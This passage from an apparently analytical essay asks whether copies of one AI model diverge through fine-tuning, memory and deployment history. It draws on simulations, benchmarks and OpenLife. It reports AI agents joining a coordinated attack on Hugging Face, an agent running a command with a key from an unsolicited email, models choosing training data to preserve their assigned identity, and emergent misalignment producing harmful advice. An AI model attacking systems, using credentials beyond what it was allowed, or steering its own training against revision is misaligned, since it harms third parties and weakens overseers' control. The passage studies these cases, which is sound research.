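4. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

In one case, a student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% afterwards. So if two accounting firms trained their copies on each other's output, a quirk one copy had picked up could reach the other, even though nobody had written it down.

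This may not happen often, though. When Nief and colleagues removed the standard opening instruction that the same student had seen during training, the rate for wolves fell back to 12.9%. The effect was weak when the adapter's rank was very low or very high, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable channel.

Even models with different weights and different makers can be hard to tell apart. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended tasks, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per task from each model. They used a program to score how similar the answers were in meaning. For answers from a single model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Most of the metaphors compared time to a river,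 and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

Random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but those were mostly answers to different requests, so they exaggerate the contrast. A fairer comparison would be with 50 people answering the same request. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. Still, the result is a reason not to treat different weights as a sign of independence, since a firm could change millions of weights by retraining its copy and find that it still compares time to a river.

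Neither finding says much about self-direction, any more than identical swimming would have done in the clonal fish.

### Learning in the weights after release

The accounting firm changes its copy by training it on the partners' memos, not on anything that happened to the copy. Individual learning would require the copy's own experience to cause the change, for instance if its software retrained the adapter each night on that day's work and corrections.

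Small programs have done something similar for years. A spam filter can adjust its settings whenever its owner marks a message as junk, so two people's filters gradually diverge. But as of October 2026 there is little sign that any widely sold language model or robot permanently updates its own weights from one user's or one machine's experience. Chai and Railton report that some agents adapt through test-time training, but a change made for one task need not last beyond it.

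Catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys old skills, is a more serious obstacle than storage. By Hu and colleagues' figures, separate adapters for 1,000 robots would together add only 35 gigabytes to a model the size of GPT-3.

A model with a single weight, *w*, might have an error of (*w* − 2)² on an old task and (*w* − 5)² on a new one. Its maker has trained it perfectly for the old task, so *w* is 2. If it then learns only from the new task, *w* moves to 5, and its error on the old task rises from 0 to 9. If it trains on both equally, *w* settles at 3.5, with an error of 2.25 on each. A real network has billions of weights and can often do both tasks well, but only if its training preserves its ability to do the old one. The maker can mix in old examples, but a robot learning alone in a warehouse may not have any.

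Fine-tuning can easily damage unrelated abilities. Every model that Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned gave fewer coherent answers on average, and for Qwen3-8B the share of coherent answers fell by more than 26 percentage points.

Research cited by Rao and colleagues shows that networks which keep learning also gradually lose plasticity, the ability to adapt to new information, partly because some of their units go dormant. One proposed remedy is to reset some units at random as learning continues. A robot that learned on its own for years might therefore need maintenance from its maker to keep learning.

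With nightly updates, a narrow lesson could also affect the copy's behaviour more broadly, this time without anyone checking the data first. If a customer often rewarded the copy for hiding bad news, it might become deceptive about much else. The maker could test each version before using it, but as with medical devices, that becomes expensive when every copy is different.

Fine-tuned copies can also be harder to run efficiently. Companies save money by processing many customers' requests together, but Hu and colleagues point out that this is hard if engineers have merged a different adapter into the weights for each customer. Keeping the adapters separate solves the problem but can slow the answers down.

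These obstacles give makers further reasons to prefer pooled learning, but they do not show that individual learning in the weights is impossible.

### Who chooses the training

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) proposes calling a system "narrow" in a given setting if a person has to change it from outside whenever the setting calls for different behaviour. By this test, a model that can discuss anything is still narrow if it needs a specialist to fine-tune it for each new job. Christensen and Hooker would call it reactive for the same reason.

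Most fine-tuning fits this description. The partners choose the 2,000 memos, and the training program adjusts the adapter to make the words of those memos more likely:

loss = −sum of log(probability of each correct next word)

A person has decided which words are correct, so the copy does not choose what it learns. If it writes shorter memos afterwards, they may be a better way to meet a goal it already had, or they may reflect a new standard from the training. Either way, the copy did not arrive at the change by evaluating its own work.

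Fine-tuning may even make a lesson less the copy's own under Mele's condition, because a copy that could delete its note about short memos cannot remove the same preference from its weights without access to its own training.

Emergent misalignment is a problem for the argument from origin. The people who trained a model on insecure code did not want it to recommend electrocution, so that tendency is not their aim in any ordinary sense. But it does not follow that the tendency is the model's own aim, because an aim can belong to nobody. In the terms of the delivery robot example, training had changed something like the model's objective, *J*, but the model had not used any rule of its own to find fault with the old objective.

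A copy directs its own training only if it chooses the training data for the effect it expects the data to have. Supplying the data is not enough. In subliminal learning, the teacher model wrote every number that the student learned from, but the researchers decided what to ask for and what to do with the answers.

Suppose the accounting copy reviews its mistakes, writes practice examples and retrains its adapter on them. If its software keeps a change only when the copy scores higher on a test the maker wrote, the copy has learned better means. If it then starts seeking out difficult VAT cases because practising on them raises its score, it has acquired a sub-goal. It would revise a standard only if it concluded that the test measured the wrong thing and chose examples to teach itself a better standard.

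*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* includes an experiment that comes closer to this than ordinary fine-tuning, although the models were choosing training data for a successor rather than for themselves. The researchers told each version that it was preparing this data, which was divided equally among six groups of examples, each teaching a different idea of what "I" refers to. The model could keep the shares equal or raise one group to half of the total. The versions trained to identify with their weights and those trained to identify with their goal each increased the group that taught their own idea in 77% of responses. The versions trained to identify with the running process did so in 69% of responses, even though no successor could be the same process.

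The choice was hypothetical and no successor existed, so the evidence is limited, but it shows models choosing training data to preserve a standard that other people had given them rather than revise it. The models resemble the parcel robot that protects its delivery goal, except that they had learned only statements about what they were.

Even a copy that chose its own training for good reasons might change in ways it didn't choose. Training itself to explain its accounts more clearly could also make it more likely to give away clients' secrets. Similarly, a person who takes a job for the money may find five years later that it has changed their politics, but they can still ask whether they approve of the change. A copy would need to be able to do the same, using a record of its earlier conduct for comparison, before the whole change could count as its own.

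## How far memory and deployment history make copies differ

Most AI agents that keep a record of their past behaviour store it as text outside the weights. If the accounting firm had never fine-tuned its year-old copy, that copy and the new one would still have the same weights, and could differ only in their current input, stored notes and random draws.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) conclude in *AI Identity* that a credential proving what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, because sampling is random and the context drifts. But unpredictable behaviour doesn't show that two copies have different characters.

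### Twenty forks in one task

Suppose a reconciliation has 20 points where a copy could go either way, and at each one the model gives one option a 90% chance and the other 10%. For example, the copy might query a missing receipt at once or leave it for later. Two copies agree at a fork if both take the likely option or both take the unlikely one:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Suppose two copies each face 20 forks, and at each one they independently take one option with 90% probability and the other with 10%. They make the same choice at any given fork 82% of the time, so the chance that they agree at all 20 is 0.82²⁰, or about 2%. The most likely path, which takes the 90% option every time, occurs in about 12% of runs.

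The partners would therefore almost always see two different records of work, even though both copies had the same chance of querying a receipt immediately. This assumes that earlier choices don't affect the odds of later ones. In practice they often do, because a model reads what it has already written, and one unusual choice can lead to many others. But if both copies restarted the task without notes, their odds would be the same as before.

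To find a difference in disposition, someone has to run each copy many times on the same input. If each copy reaches the receipt fork 100 times, the standard error of its rate is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

and the standard error of the difference between the two rates is about 0.04. Identical copies could easily produce rates of 90% and 84%, but they would almost never produce 90% and 60%.

Copies that do different work can also look less alike than they are. If one copy spends March on payroll and another spends it on VAT, their transcripts will have little in common. Unless the software saves something from that month, the copies will have the same dispositions in April.

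### How memory makes a chance difference last

Memory can turn a lucky draw into a habit. Imagine that the firm's software saves every memo a copy writes. Before each new memo, it shows the copy one saved memo, picked at random, and the copy matches its length. The store begins with one short memo and one long one. If the copy has since written *n* memos, and *S* of them were short, then

chance that the next memo is short = (1 + *S*) / (2 + *n*)

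Every copy starts with a 50% chance of writing a short memo. After 100 memos, a copy that has written 80 short ones has a 79% chance of writing another, while a copy that has written 30 has a 30% chance. Under this process, called a Pólya urn, a copy is equally likely to have written any number of short memos from 0 to 100 by that point. If the software saved nothing and each memo were a coin toss, about 96% of copies would have written between 40 and 60 short ones.

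Two copies with the same weights and the same work can therefore develop different and fairly stable habits through early luck. Similar feedback may make a slightly bold mouse bolder. The copies then differ in disposition, not just in their transcripts, but neither has judged that its memos are the right length.

### Ten agents on an empty grid

*Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2024) reports an early experiment with agents that started out almost identical. Ten agents shared an empty grid of 50 by 50 squares. All used the same Llama 2 model and began with no persona or memories, so they differed only in name and position. At each of 100 steps, each agent messaged any others within five squares, wrote a summary of its situation to serve as its memory, and chose a move.

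The researchers gave the agents the Myers-Briggs test, a 93-question quiz that sorts people into 16 personality types, at the beginning and the end. Nine agents began as one type and the tenth as a closely related one. By the end, the agents were spread across five types, with four agents in the most common one. The agents also began to share inventions. One mentioned a hidden treasure, others took up the idea, and by step 100 one agent's memory described an alliance of ten explorers searching for it.

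The change in types probably exaggerates how much the agents diverged. Their first answers were close to 50/50 on three of the test's four scales, so a few different answers could change an agent's type. Takata and his co-authors also ran a control in which no agent received messages, with ten runs for each communication range. The agents developed fewer types when they couldn't talk. But the most common type was the same in every condition, and it wasn't the type that nearly all the agents in the main run had started with. Talking seems to have made the agents more varied, but some of the change apparently didn't depend on it.

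*Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) describes several later studies of this kind. In one, by the same three researchers, agents took on different roles in the El Farol bar problem, where each person must decide whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. The paper criticises such studies for leaving unclear how the individuality they observe emerges. The memo example suggests one possible mechanism, since each agent on the grid also read its own last summary before writing the next.

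### Fifty agents in the same world, ten times

A single run cannot show which differences were likely from the start and which were accidents. For *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), Alisch, Murthy and colleagues therefore ran the same simulated world ten times, with 50 agents using one model, Qwen3.5. Each agent had a persona (a fixed written description of a character) and a memory that it wrote itself. The agents had no task, but could post publicly, send private messages and join group chats. The runs covered about 700 hours in total.

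In every world, the agents contacted many others at first and then settled into a few lasting pairs. Pairs that formed in at least five of the ten worlds were 2.7 times as common as expected by chance, even after the researchers allowed for how many lasting partners each agent tended to have. Because nothing carries over from one world to the next, this recurrence must come from what the agents started with. Other pairs formed in some worlds but not others.

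Similar personalities did little to predict which pairs of agents lasted. The emotions and traits that the two agents expressed in their first two hours of contact were a better predictor, though only a modest one. Pairs whose expression was both well matched and unusually strong lasted at up to 1.3 times the average rate. The researchers found the same pairs re-forming more often than chance only with their main model and set of personas.

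Researchers also tested the effect of memory by moving it between agents. They paired an agent that had a strongly authoritarian persona with 20 ordinary agents. When an ordinary agent kept its persona but received the authoritarian's memory, its scores on a set of personality tests moved about 60% of the way towards the authoritarian's. Giving it the authoritarian's persona but keeping its own memory had almost as large an effect. In a running world, an agent that restarted with another agent's memory and conversations behaved like that agent from its next turn.

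These results suggest that stored text can affect an agent's conduct about as much as the character description its maker gives it. However, all 20 pairs used the same authoritarian donor. An authoritarian agent will tend to write authoritarian notes, so the transplant may have passed on the persona as well as anything the donor had learned. Swapping memories between two agents with the same persona but different histories would better test what experience adds.

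### Six agents over twelve weeks

The 50 agents' worlds lasted days, whereas in *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, until mid-June 2026, without assigning them tasks. Each agent could rewrite the files that described who it was and how it should act, and the software showed it these files every time it woke. One agent spent most of its daily budget on being woken every five minutes. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it named itself sami and rewrote its file around a greeting to "the next self who wakes up".

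To measure how distinct the agents became, the researchers converted their texts into lists of numbers that represent meaning and calculated a silhouette score:

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / (the larger of *a* and *b*)

For each text, *a* is its average distance from the same agent's other texts, and *b* is its average distance from the texts of the most similar other agent. If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.4, *s* is 0.25. A score near zero means the agents' texts are hard to tell apart.

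The average score for the agents' unprompted work was near zero in early April, rose until mid-May, and then stayed well above its starting level. The average for their conversations with one another and with people stayed near zero throughout. Masumori and colleagues say that the scores reflect the agents' concerns and actions, not a stable personality.

The six agents used four different models, so most were not copies of one another, and the researchers kept changing the system while it ran. In late April they removed an instruction saying that the agents had no independent goals, and began describing them as artificial life. Sami and another agent, uro, are the best comparison for this debate because both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sami wrote essays, while uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music. But the published score covers all six agents together, so it doesn't show how far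 these two diverged or whether their memories caused the difference.

OpenLife also tried to give its agents something at stake, as the self-maintenance view requires. Each call to a model used part of an agent's budget, and an agent that ran out of money would stop. No agent earned enough to keep running. Sami sold one copy of a book for $5, and the researchers supported all six agents with an allowance of $15 a day.

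Even this unusually long record shows what the agents wrote about and did, but gives only indirect evidence of what they valued. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have followed copies of one model through months of ordinary use and measured whether their values or goals drifted apart. Such a study would need to give every copy the same choices many times each month, with and without its stored memory. Otherwise, researchers could mistake random variation from sampling or a change in workload for drift.

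### The split among agents in the Hugging Face incident

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used a shared message board during the July incident, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents were instances of a single internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. This looks like a large natural experiment in which near-identical systems made opposite choices.

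METR investigated why agents joined, and found that they thought the attack would help the group and were inclined to help their peers. It did not investigate why the others stayed out, but its figures suggest that timing was the main reason. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack took part. About 500 of all 1,200 agents did not, but at most 53 of those were active around that time, and many of the rest may never have faced the choice.

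At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious. The refusal could have come from a different history, a different task or an unlikely random draw. Rerunning that agent many times from the same point could show how likely it was to refuse.

### Remembering an identity and acting on it

Even when two copies have different notes, the notes may have little effect on how the copies act. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) presents a benchmark that separates an agent's ability to recall a fact about itself, to combine several such facts into a description, and to act on its stored values in a new situation.

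Researchers wrote 16 artificial identities and put each one in a file that the agent read at the start of every conversation. They tested three versions of GPT-5.6 with 32 sets of questions, which produced 1,536 responses. Each identity included a "parent", an earlier identity from which the agent supposedly descended. When asked directly, the agents named the parent in all 48 cases. When asked to describe themselves in four sentences, including where they came from, they named it in one of 48.

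The wording of the question made a large difference. In a follow-up with eight identities, none of the agents' descriptions included all three identifying details until the researchers asked for those details by name, and then seven of the eight did. The accounting copy might likewise recite its note about short memos when asked and still write a long one. Someone would have to look at the memos to find out whether the note guides its work.

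The benchmark includes pairs of identities for which the right answers to the same question are opposite, so an agent cannot pass both by giving a sensible default answer. This is a good way to test whether a stored value affects a decision. But the researchers took only one sample for each combination of identity, model and question, and the scores depended on which model did the marking. Claude marked one set of responses an average of 12.5 percentage points lower than GPT-6 Astra did. The benchmark also measures how well agents follow identities written for them, so it cannot show whether an agent develops one over time.

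### Three tests of a difference

These cases contain several kinds of difference, and three questions help to sort them.

- **Does the difference survive a change of task?** A copy that has adopted clarity as a standard should write clearer tax letters as well as clearer reconciliations. If it explains itself only in reconciliations, it may have picked up a habit from the examples in its notes.
- **Does it vanish when someone deletes the memory?** If two copies have the same weights, instructions and tools, deleting everything they have stored must make their dispositions the same again. A difference that remains has some other source. Vanishing doesn't make a difference any less real, since a person would also lose much of what she had learned if someone erased her memories.
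- **Did the system choose what to keep?** This question bears on the weak reading of premise 3, that copies change but the changes are not their own. If a customer writes the notes, or the software saves everything, the copy has not decided what will guide it later.

Some of the answers below are inferences, because the researchers did not run all three tests.

| Case | Survives a change of task? | Vanishes without the memory? | Did the system choose what to keep? |
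|---|---|---|---|
| Memo lengths in the Pólya urn | Only if the copy applies the habit elsewhere | Yes, every copy returns to 50% | No, the software saved every memo |
| Takata and colleagues' ten agents | Partly, because it showed up in a questionnaire | Probably, because they began almost alike | Partly, because they had to write a summary but chose its content |
| Alisch and colleagues' fifty agents | Yes, in personality tests and in live behaviour | Not entirely, because their personas differed | Yes, though a persona written by others influenced the choice |
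| Masumori and colleagues' six agents | Not in conversation | Probably not, because most used different models | Largely, with suggestions from other software |
| Zhao and Zhao's installed identities | Not reliably, because wording changed what appeared | Mostly, judging by an early version | No, the researchers wrote them |

The entry for the installed identities is based on an unusually direct comparison that Zhao and Zhao made while developing the benchmark. Agents scored 11.3% with no information about their identity and 94.0% when the prompt kept repeating it. Zhao and Zhao later changed the questions, so these scores do not apply exactly to the final version.

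If most of the agents that stayed out in the Hugging Face case never faced the choice, there may be no difference in disposition to test, just as there was none between the copies that spent March on payroll and VAT.

The OpenLife agents are the best evidence of a system choosing what to keep. Background software searches an agent's experience for recurring lessons and proposes changes to the file that describes how the agent should act. The agent can adopt or ignore these changes. An agent called liv once accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. The agents later began to record how much they trusted each contact and to check results instead of relying on what others claimed.

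The agents may only have found a better way to avoid being cheated, which would be a change of means, even though they appear to find fault with earlier conduct and judge later conduct differently. A difference can therefore pass all three tests without showing self-direction. To show that an agent had revised a standard, researchers would need to find it keeping to the new one even when this set back its earlier aim, as the delivery robot did when it gave up points to let patients sleep.

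### Memories that outlast the model

If a maker replaces its model every few months, a copy's notes may outlast its weights. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) define a persistent agent as an identity file, a memory, and a "body" of code, prompts and tools. The model, the computer and the chat application are all replaceable. By this definition, the accounting copy would remain the same agent after an upgrade to new weights, and the new copy would be a different agent even if both used the same model.

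To test the design, the researchers moved an agent from one AI system, Codex, to another, Muse, and back. It completed all five round trips, as well as five control runs in which it stayed on the same system. The researchers say these results show that records and unfinished tasks can survive a move, but not that the agent behaves the same way afterwards. For example, a new model might interpret "make it clear to the client" quite differently.

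The design also limits the agent's control over itself. People control changes to the identity file, and explicit rules determine which facts enter the memory. An agent with this design could learn a great deal without being free to rewrite its account of what it stands for.

Zhao and Zhao distinguish three things that can happen to a stored memory. In migration, the agent moves to a new system and the old one has to stop acting for it. This is the only case of the three that leaves one obvious successor. In replication, two systems run from the same saved state. In a fork, the new agent has its own identity and private memory, and someone governs it separately.

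Such a memory can count as individual learning even though anyone with access can copy it. Weights are just as easy to copy, so if being copyable disqualified a change, no ordinary digital system could learn individually. Only something like a mortal chip, whose learned settings work on no other hardware, would qualify. The year-old accounting copy's notes came from its own work, so they are individual learning for as long as they stay with that copy.

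If the firm also installs those notes in Leeds, the London copy has still learned from its own work, but the notes no longer make the two copies differ. If the firm merges their notes every night, the copies pool what they learn. Something similar happened in OpenLife when one agent exposed a fraudulent marketplace and the others received the warning without falling for it themselves.
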